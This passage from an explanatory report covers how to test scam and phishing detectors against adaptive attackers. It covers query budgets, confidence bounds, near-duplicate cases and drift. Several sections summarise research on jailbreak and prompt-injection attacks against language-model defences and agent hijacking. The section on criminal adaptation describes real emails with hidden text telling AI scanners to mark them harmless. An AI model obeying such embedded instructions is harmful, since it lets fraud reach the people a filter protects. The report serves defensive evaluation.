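| 200 | 98% | 10% |

A test with one attempt per scam can't distinguish the two sets. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains the general case of language models that try the same problems repeatedly. The chance of failing on any one problem shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, but the average chance of failure over many problems can shrink much more slowly because the hardest ones remain unsolved.

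Real results show the same pattern. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) attacked a language model that sorts security alerts and closes those it classifies as harmless. The attacker saw only the verdict. Of the attacks that the model had originally caught, 22% got through on the first attempt and 56% within eight. If every attack had a 22% chance on each attempt, about 86% would have got through within eight. When the US government's AI safety institute repeated attempts to hijack AI agents, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, according to Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance, the rate would have exceeded 80% by the second attempt.

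Testers should therefore plot the share of items with at least one valid pass against the number of attempts. A curve that rises early and then flattens means that the attack has reached its limit, though a better attack might succeed on more items. A curve that is still rising at the end gives only a lower limit on the danger.

*Raze to the Ground* (Montaruli, Demetrio and colleagues, 2023) plotted such curves for laboratory detectors of phishing websites, using designs tested earlier in *SpacePhish* (Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan). Every detector's threshold was set for a false alarm rate of 1%, and the attacks changed 100 phishing pages while keeping each page's appearance and function. A random forest caught 97% of the unaltered pages. It still caught 96% and 90% of them after two simple *SpacePhish* attacks that used no feedback. After 11 queries of the new attack it caught 53%, and after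 about 30 it caught none. The other detectors' detection rates also fell to zero.

Testing with only the simple attacks would have made the random forest look robust. However, the new attack had favorable conditions, since it received the detector's numerical score after each query and the researchers had designed their changes around features that published detectors commonly use. Montaruli and colleagues left tests on commercial detectors for future work. *ALIBI* (2026) found a similar curve for language models that look for security flaws in code. More than half of the attacks succeeded after about 10 queries, and around 90% after 30.

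#### The best attack for each item

Testers usually try several attacks, and the average evasion rate can greatly understate how much an attacker could get through by trying them all. Suppose a detector catches 100 scam texts in their original form, and each of three attacks gets 30 of them past it. The average evasion rate is 30%, but an attacker who tries all three gets anywhere from 30 texts through, if the attacks succeed on the same ones, to 90, if each succeeds on different ones.

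*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends scoring a defence against whichever attack works best on each item. The tester should count every attack tried on the item as an attempt, since a fraudster wouldn't know in advance which one would work. If the detector's verdicts vary at random, the tester should also resubmit the items that passed, because trying more attacks lets more items through by luck.

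### Why earlier tests missed the weaknesses

Research on image classifiers showed how easily a weak attack can make a defence look strong. "Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" (2018), which got around seven of nine published defences, defined an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of it and limited only by the threat model. Anyone who later changes the defence needs a new attack that takes the change into account.

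Testing against adaptive attacks then became normal, but defences still failed. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got around all thirteen of the newer defences they examined, although nearly all of the designers had tried adaptive attacks themselves. The successful attacks were simpler than the ones the designers had tried, but no single attack would have worked on all thirteen. Designers had often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adjusting it to their own. A tester who buys a standard attack program and runs it unchanged may repeat this mistake.

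Language model defences have also failed against attacks that adapt to them. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve defences against jailbreaks, which get a model to produce forbidden content, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material the model reads. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

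Four of the twelve defenses were separate detectors that flag suspicious text, which makes them the closest to a spam filter. The adaptive attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them, including a commercial Google product, and 71% of the time against the fourth. The attack had access to each detector's confidence score, which few spammers have. Nasr and colleagues still consider such detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

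They also held a contest with more than 500 human attackers. On a selection of the same tasks, the automated search succeeded on 69%, while the people collectively succeeded on all of them. A program's failure is therefore weak evidence of safety, although comparing one program with a whole crowd doesn't show that a typical person is the better attacker. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand, because a model that judges success can be fooled too.

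### Repairing the detector and attacking again

The usual repair is to add the successful attacks to the training data, but a filter that catches those attacks may still miss new ones. Suppose an attacker gets 50 of 100 scam texts past a filter, and the retrained filter catches 48 of those 50. If a new search with the same budget then gets 45 of the 100 texts past the retrained filter, the repair has hardly helped.

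The gap was large for one image defence from 2018. Its designers trained it on attacks from their own program, and it then classified 80% of attacked images correctly. A stronger attack reduced this to 30%, below the roughly 50% achieved by an ordinary model trained on good attacks. One of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested had also learned from known attacks. Attacks against it succeeded 2% of the time in a fixed test and 96% of the time in an adaptive one.

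Some researchers are more hopeful. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, concludes that training attackers and defenders against each other in a loop makes phishing detectors more robust. *Can We End the Cat-and-Mouse Game?* (2025) simulates such a loop. Its phishing strategies evolve over many generations, and the program periodically updates the simulated victim's knowledge. Such loops are better than a single round of retraining, but the gain is certain only against the attacker in the loop. A detector can learn patterns specific to that attacker and do worse against others. Similarly, Chen and colleagues' filters did well on phishing from some language models and badly on phishing from others.

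After a repair, the tester should therefore run several checks:

- Resend the attacks that passed before, to confirm that the repair works on them.
- Produce fresh items with the same attack, to see whether the detector has learned more than the examples.
- Build a new attack with knowledge of the repair, preferably with a different generator or a different person.
- Measure the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic again.

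The tester should publish the whole curve of evasion rate against number of queries, from before and after the repair, so that outsiders can judge the gain. They can't do that for Resemble AI's retrained voice detector. If a repair raises the number of queries an attacker typically needs from 10 to 500, the final evasion rate may not change, but the repair could still stop anyone who can't make 500 attempts.

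### Whether real attackers can try this often

Many practitioners object that test attackers have advantages that real ones lack, such as clear feedback, which Facebook's spammers don't get. Apruzzese and colleagues also quote the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who says that the expensive part of an attack is building a tool that produces many different attacks with no common signature, not finding an evasion.

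Failed attempts can also expose the attacker. In the alert-sorting test, the model flagged about 85% of the attacker's attempts as malicious, and an operator could have used that burst of alarms to find the source. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert defenders.

Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, turned this objection into a measure of cost:

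cost = (all queries × basic cost) + (flagged queries × extra cost of a flag)

Debenedetti and colleagues tested two attacks on a commercial detector of sexual images. The standard attack needed 225 queries, of which the detector flagged 172. A version designed to avoid flags needed 311 queries, but only 79 were flagged. If a platform restricts an account after seven violations, as Meta's published policy did, the standard attack would use up about 25 accounts and the modified one about 12. The modified attack looks less efficient if only total queries are counted. The researchers therefore recommend reporting both total and flagged queries, and this would suit tests of fraud detectors too.

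Account limits slow attackers down, but attackers can get around them. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026), which concerns the copying of language models, points out that attackers can make more queries by paying for more access or using several accounts. They can also avoid the limits by practising on a similar detector and relying on the same evasions to work on the real one, or by practising on a copy of the real one if it runs on users' phones. Even if most attackers run out of attempts before finding a weakness, the weakness remains. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026) notes that an easy way to evade a phishing website detector stays available until somebody changes the detector.

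The limits help less when the attacker can reuse a success. A spammer who finds one version of a text that passes can send it to a million people, so losing 25 accounts to find it is a minor expense. A card thief gets much less from each success. At the $25 a card assumed in the earlier example, 50 blocked payments could cost the thief $1,250 in cards, more than twice the $575 profit on the phone. A budget of 50 attempts may therefore be too low for testing a spam filter and too high for testing a payment model.

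A tester can settle part of this disagreement by running the attack twice, once with the feedback and account limits a real fraudster would face, and once with access to the detector's scores and a large budget. If the attack fails under realistic limits but succeeds easily without them, the detector depends on secrecy and rate limits, and the operator needs to protect both.

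## What a fixed scenario set can and cannot show

An adaptive test takes skilled people and many attempts, so a company can't run one every time it updates a detector, but it can run a fixed scenario set overnight. A good score on the set doesn't show that the detector is robust, because a robust detector must also catch scams that are not in the set.

### What fixed sets do well

Fixed scenario sets are good at exposing failures. If a detector gives no warning during a scam call, and still gives none when the tester repeats the call, it misses that call, however many others it catches.

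They are also the fairest way to compare two products, or two versions of one product, because both face the same cases. The tester should compare the results case by case. Suppose a company runs 200 scams through the old and new versions of its detector, with these invented results:

| | New version catches | New version misses |
|---|---|---|
| Old version catches | 162 | 8 |
| Old version misses | 14 | 16 |

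The detection rate rose from 85% to 88%, but the two versions disagreed on only 22 scams. The new version caught 14 of those, and the old version caught the other 8. Two equally good versions would produce a split at least that uneven about 29% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the update helped. The 8 scams that only the old version caught are regressions, and someone should read them. If 6 of them are fake bank calls, the update may have made the detector worse at catching those calls, even though the overall rate rose.

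False alarm rates from a fixed set carry over to real use better than detection rates do, because legitimate senders such as banks and delivery companies aren't looking for wording that gets a scam past the detector. But the legitimate items must include hard cases. Microsoft (2026) describes a rule its researchers wrote to find emails containing a range of invisible characters that attackers use to hide text. The first version also flagged legitimate emails containing the flag emojis of England, Scotland or Wales, which use the same characters, and a test set without those emojis would have missed the problem.

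### Reporting a small set of hard controls

*An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* shows how to report results from a small test set. The researchers stress-tested their laboratory detector on 76 harmless but scam-like conversations, leaving out phone numbers, links, email addresses and brand names so that it had to judge the conversation itself. They reported a false alarm rate of 6.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.8% to 14.5% and a breakdown by type.

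| Type of harmless conversation | Conversations | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 10 | 2 |
| Gift cards | 10 | 1 |
| Family emergency | 9 | 1 |
| Finance and cryptocurrency | 9 | 1 |
| Bank alerts, recruiters, marketplaces and customer support | 38 | 0 |

The interval for the false alarm rate, 2.8% to 14.5%, is more useful than the 6.6% estimate. Suppose 1% of conversations like these are scams and the detector catches 98.4% of them, its detection rate on the researchers' main benchmark. About one warning in four would be correct at a false alarm rate of 2.8%, but only about one in sixteen at 14.5%.

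The breakdown can suggest where to look for problems, but the groups are too small to give reliable rates. Two false alarms in ten wrong-number conversations are compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 51%. There were no false alarms in the ten bank alerts, but the true rate could still be as high as 26%.

On 150 other harmless conversations, most of them everyday chats, the detector raised 4 false alarms, a rate of 2.7% with an interval of 1.0% to 6.7%. The two intervals overlap, so the higher rate on the hard set could be due to chance. But a company that published only the 2.7% would be reporting the rate for chats that few people would mistake for a scam. The researchers wrote the 76 conversations themselves, so the rate on real messages of this kind is unknown.

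### Too few cases

Suppose a detector catches all 50 scams in a set. If its true miss rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)^50. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give the general formula for medical trials in which no patient suffers a side effect:

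upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 50 scams, the upper bound on the miss rate is 5.8%. A carrier that handles 100,000 scam calls could therefore miss 5,800 of them, even with a detector that caught all 50 scams in the test.

| Independent scams, all caught | Highest miss rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives nearly the same answer for all but the smallest sets. One miss among the 50 would raise the bound to 9.1%.

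The usual formula for a confidence interval fails here because it gives an interval from 100% to 100% for a perfect score. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against that formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred cases.

The value of a clean result also depends on how rare misses are. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows this for safety tests of AI models, and the same arithmetic applies to detectors. Suppose a company says an update halved its detector's miss rate. If the rate was 10% and is now supposedly 5%, catching 50 scams in a row is 15 times as likely at the new rate as at the old one, which is good evidence for the claim. If the rate was 1% and is now supposedly 0.5%, the same result is only 1.3 times as likely. At those lower rates, the detector would have to catch 458 scams in a row for the result to be ten times as likely.

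### Near-duplicate cases

The 5.8% bound assumes 50 independent cases. Testers often write a few scripts and then vary the names, banks and amounts. If the 50 calls are five scripts with ten versions each, a detector that catches one version of a script will probably catch the other nine. In the extreme case, all ten versions of a script pass or fail together, so the set behaves like five cases and the bound rises to 45%.

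*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes a sliding scale between these extremes. Survey statisticians calculate the effective number of cases as

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

where *m* is the number of versions of each script and *ρ* is the correlation between the results for versions of the same script. Putting that number into the formula for the bound gives an approximate answer for the 50 calls:

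| Correlation between versions | Effective number of cases | Highest miss rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 5.8% |
| 0.2 | 18 | 15% |
| 0.5 | 9 | 28% |
| 1 | 5 | 45% |

A perfect score gives no information about the correlation, because every result is the same. The tester has to estimate the correlation from an earlier test that had some misses, or assume the worst case.

The correlation can be high or low. Qiu (2026) measured it for language models in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*. It was about 0.74 for maths problems made from templates, but only about 0.04 for programming tasks from the same software project. For the maths problems, scores on 100 problems from 100 templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points, compared with 9.2 points for 100 problems from ten templates. With ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score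 only about half the time.

Near-duplicates can also make product rankings meaningless. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of advice on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions per underlying rule. After correcting for the similarity, the researchers found that the whole set provided as much information as about 130 independent questions, or one for every 40 it contained. The top three language models were too close to rank.

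A set of real scams can also be repetitive, because scammers reuse scripts. *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (Ma, Yanai and colleagues, 2026) reduced 102,054 US scam reports to 18 recurring scenarios. It also linked reports that shared a phone number, email address, website or internet address, and the largest group contained 3,809 reports. Some of these links may be false, since unrelated scammers can use the same hosting company. Even so, 50 reports from one month could come from far fewer than 50 scammers.

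The same caution applies to the detector from the stress test, which also caught all 83 romance scams in a public collection. The researchers give a 95% interval of 95.6% to 100% for its detection rate. But the fraudsters in all 83 conversations were talking to the same person, who had compiled the collection, so the conversations may provide less evidence than 83 independent cases would.

Testing several versions of one script can still show which changes in wording cause a miss, but the tester should report the number of scripts as well as the number of calls.

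### Unrepresentative scripts

Even a large set of independent scams can misstate a detector's real detection rate if its mix of scams differs from real traffic. Suppose a detector catches 98% of fake delivery texts and 60% of "wrong number" texts. It will catch about 90% of a test set made up of 80% delivery scams and 20% wrong-number scams. If the real mix is 30% delivery scams and 70% wrong-number scams, it will catch only about 71%.

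Testers often build scenario sets from messages that a filter has already blocked, which leaves out the ones that get through. In *An Overview of 7726 User Reports*, Agarwal, Suarez-Tangil and Vasek (2025) studied texts that had passed a UK mobile operator's filters and that customers then reported. They identified 213,659 different scam texts over four months in 2024. The six types of scam known from earlier research on blocked texts covered only 40% of them. Six new types, including fake jobs and fake debts, covered another 16%, and the remaining 44% fitted none of the twelve. A language model sorted the texts, so these shares are approximate, although its labels mostly agreed with human labels in a sample.

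Agarwal and colleagues also found no link in 78% of the scam texts. That figure is probably too high, because they set aside 123,428 texts whose links no security scanner had flagged, and some of these must have been scams. If they all were, the share without a link would be about half. Either way, a test set containing only texts with links would leave out many of the scam texts that customers receive.

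User reports are also biased, because people don't report scams they still believe. A tester can combine several sources and publish the detection rate for each type of scam, so that readers can weight the rates by the mix of scams they face.

### Cases the developer has seen

If the developer has seen the test cases, a high score may only mean that the detector recognises those cases. This can happen without cheating. Suppose a company tries 20 versions of its detector on the same 50 scams, and every version has a true detection rate of 90%. If their errors are independent, there is a 91% chance that at least one version catches 48 or more. If the company releases that version, it will report a detection rate of at least 96%.

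The stress test guarded against this by fixing the detector's instructions, thresholds and rules before the final run. After correcting some labels and adding ten messages in a separate collection of texts, it also checked that the detector still caught every phishing text whose label had not changed. But many of the test conversations came from public websites, so the detector's language model might have seen some of them during training.

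Near-duplicates of training data can also leak into the test. When Qiu first divided the maths templates into two groups, most of the original questions behind the smaller group also had an easier or harder version in the larger group. A tester who divides scam calls into training and test sets should keep all versions of a script in the same set.

Testers can check whether a detector's published score is inflated by writing new cases in the same way as the old ones. If the detector catches 48 of 50 published scams but only 35 of 50 new ones, the score probably is inflated. Developers need to see the cases in a regression test to fix the failures, so a company should keep a separate private set for measuring the detection rate. Even a private set becomes less reliable as developers choose between versions by their scores on it, so it needs new cases from time to time.

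### Drift

A score also gets out of date as fraud and legitimate traffic change. In one unusually clear case, Microsoft's rule for invisible characters matched about 21,000 emails on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day. The second day's matches came mostly from a phishing campaign offering business loans, which had started putting the characters inside financial words. Daily volume peaked at 2.37 million on 26 February and dropped sharply after 15 May. The campaign had begun before it adopted this trick and continued after abandoning it. A test set from January would have contained almost none of these emails, and a set from March might have contained too many to represent the summer.

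Other changes are seasonal. Ma and colleagues found that reports of people impersonating the US tax authority peaked around the 2025 filing deadline, while student loan scams increased between July and September. Legitimate messages about tax and loans presumably rise at similar times, so the false alarm rate may also change.

Keeping an old set and adding a new one separates changes in the detector from changes in the fraud. In this invented example, the tester runs both versions of a detector on both sets:

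| | January scams caught | June scams caught |
|---|---|---|
| January version | 90% | 65% |
| June version | 92% | 80% |

The detector's maker did a lot of work, without which the detection rate on current scams would have been 65%. On the January set, this work seems to have improved the detector only slightly. Customers are still worse off than in January because the fraud changed faster than the detector.

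### An attacker who responds

The bounds of 6% and 45% apply only to scams drawn in the same way as the test cases. An attacker who searches for scams the detector misses doesn't draw them that way, so this limit remains even if the set is large, current and secret.

Suppose scammers could choose from 1,000 scripts, of which a detector misses 20. A tester who picks 50 at random will find no misses more than a third of the time, and will correctly conclude that the miss rate is probably below 6%. But a scammer who finds one of the 20 can use it on every call, and the detector will miss them all. Testing all 1,000 scripts would reveal the 20, but the scammer can write a new one. The AI agents in AgentPhishing caught every email in an old phishing sample, but several failed badly against emails adapted to them.

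A failed attack can be better evidence of robustness than a long run of passes, as long as the attack usually beats weak detectors. Kaur gives an example with invented rates, in which an attack campaign succeeds 90% of the time against a weak detector and 10% of the time against a strong one. If the campaign fails once, the result favours the strong detector by 9 to 1. A fixed set would need about 4,400 passes in a row to provide the same evidence, if the weak detector misses one case in 1,000 and the strong one misses one in 2,000. An attack that succeeds equally often against both provides no evidence. A tester can check whether an attack beats weak detectors by first running it on one with a known weakness.

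### How criminals have adapted

Several companies have published first-hand accounts of real attackers changing their methods. *AkiraBot* (2025), by the security company SentinelOne's research team, SentinelLABS, describes a program that posted advertisements for dubious marketing services through websites' contact forms and chat windows. The program used a language model to write a different message for each website, based on the site's text, so filters couldn't identify the messages by repeated wording. It also kept changing the web addresses in the messages and used several methods to get past tests meant to block bots.

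The program's logs listed more than 420,000 targeted websites. The logs from January 2025 recorded over 80,000 successes and about 11,000 failures. The operator's program counted a success when it submitted a message, even if a spam filter later stopped it, so the 88% success rate does not measure how often messages evaded filters. The effect of the individual wording is also unknown, because nobody sent the same websites a standard message for comparison. SentinelLABS says only that the wording likely helped.

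Microsoft (2025) reported a small phishing campaign that it detected on 18 August 2025. The attackers sent an attachment disguised as a PDF and hid its harmful code among business terms. Microsoft's AI tool classified the code as probably written by a language model, mainly because it was wordy and needlessly complicated, which is evidence but not proof. The disguise did not change the suspicious addressing of the emails or the attachment's link to a known phishing site, and Microsoft used these and other signals to block the campaign.

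Other attackers write text specifically for AI filters. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* reports a fake invoice sent in September 2025, with hidden text instructing a language model to classify it as harmless. *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, 2026) describes a similar attempt in a campaign to steal passwords. Sublime Security, the email security company where Scholten and Filar work, has also found phishing emails that apply the old trick of adding good words to this newer kind of filter, by hiding harmless text from a real shopping newsletter.

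Attempts like these are a good reason to include hidden text in a test, but they don't show that hidden text works. A researcher who had seen a few dozen cases in one week told IT Brew, "We did not see it work."

Field reports rarely include the counts needed to calculate an evasion rate. Security companies also learn most about the attacks they catch, so a trick that always evades detection may never appear in their reports.

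The invisible-character campaign comes closest to providing a rate. Microsoft says it flagged over 99% of the messages using filter layers that did not rely on spotting the characters. This shows that the trick did little against the whole system, but not how much it weakened the part that reads the text. Even so, 1% of a day's messages at the campaign's peak was about 23,700 emails. ActiveCampaign, the marketing platform the attackers used to send them, compared messages with and without the characters and said its own checks gave the same verdicts, but it published no figures.

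### A checklist for published claims

Someone reading that a detector is robust, or that it stops 99% of scams, can ask these questions:

1. What did the tester attack? The claim should name the product, open-source filter or laboratory model, with its version, its settings and the date. A score for features, like Leviathan's for phones, is not a detection rate.
2. What was the false alarm rate at the same threshold? Look for legitimate items that resemble scams, and for a separate rate on ordinary traffic.
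3. How many independent cases were there? Count scripts or campaigns rather than messages, and look for a confidence interval. Omdia's phone scorecard doesn't give the number of messages at all.
4. Where did the scams come from? A set of blocked messages leaves out those that passed, and an old set leaves out new kinds of fraud.
5. Who had seen the cases before the test? The developer may have trained on them, chosen a version by its score on them, or supplied them.
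6. What does the percentage measure? It could be an evasion rate, a drop in accuracy or a share of all attempts.
7. Would the changed items still work as fraud? For payments, check that the attack kept its records valid as it went, as in *FraudBench*.
8. Could the attacker learn? Look for the attacker's knowledge, the feedback and the number of attempts, and check whether successes were still rising when the test stopped.
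9. If the company repaired the detector, did anyone attack it again? Catching the old attacks is only a regression test.
10. Who paid for the test, and can outsiders see the results for each case? A sponsor doesn't make a result wrong, but the individual results let others check it.
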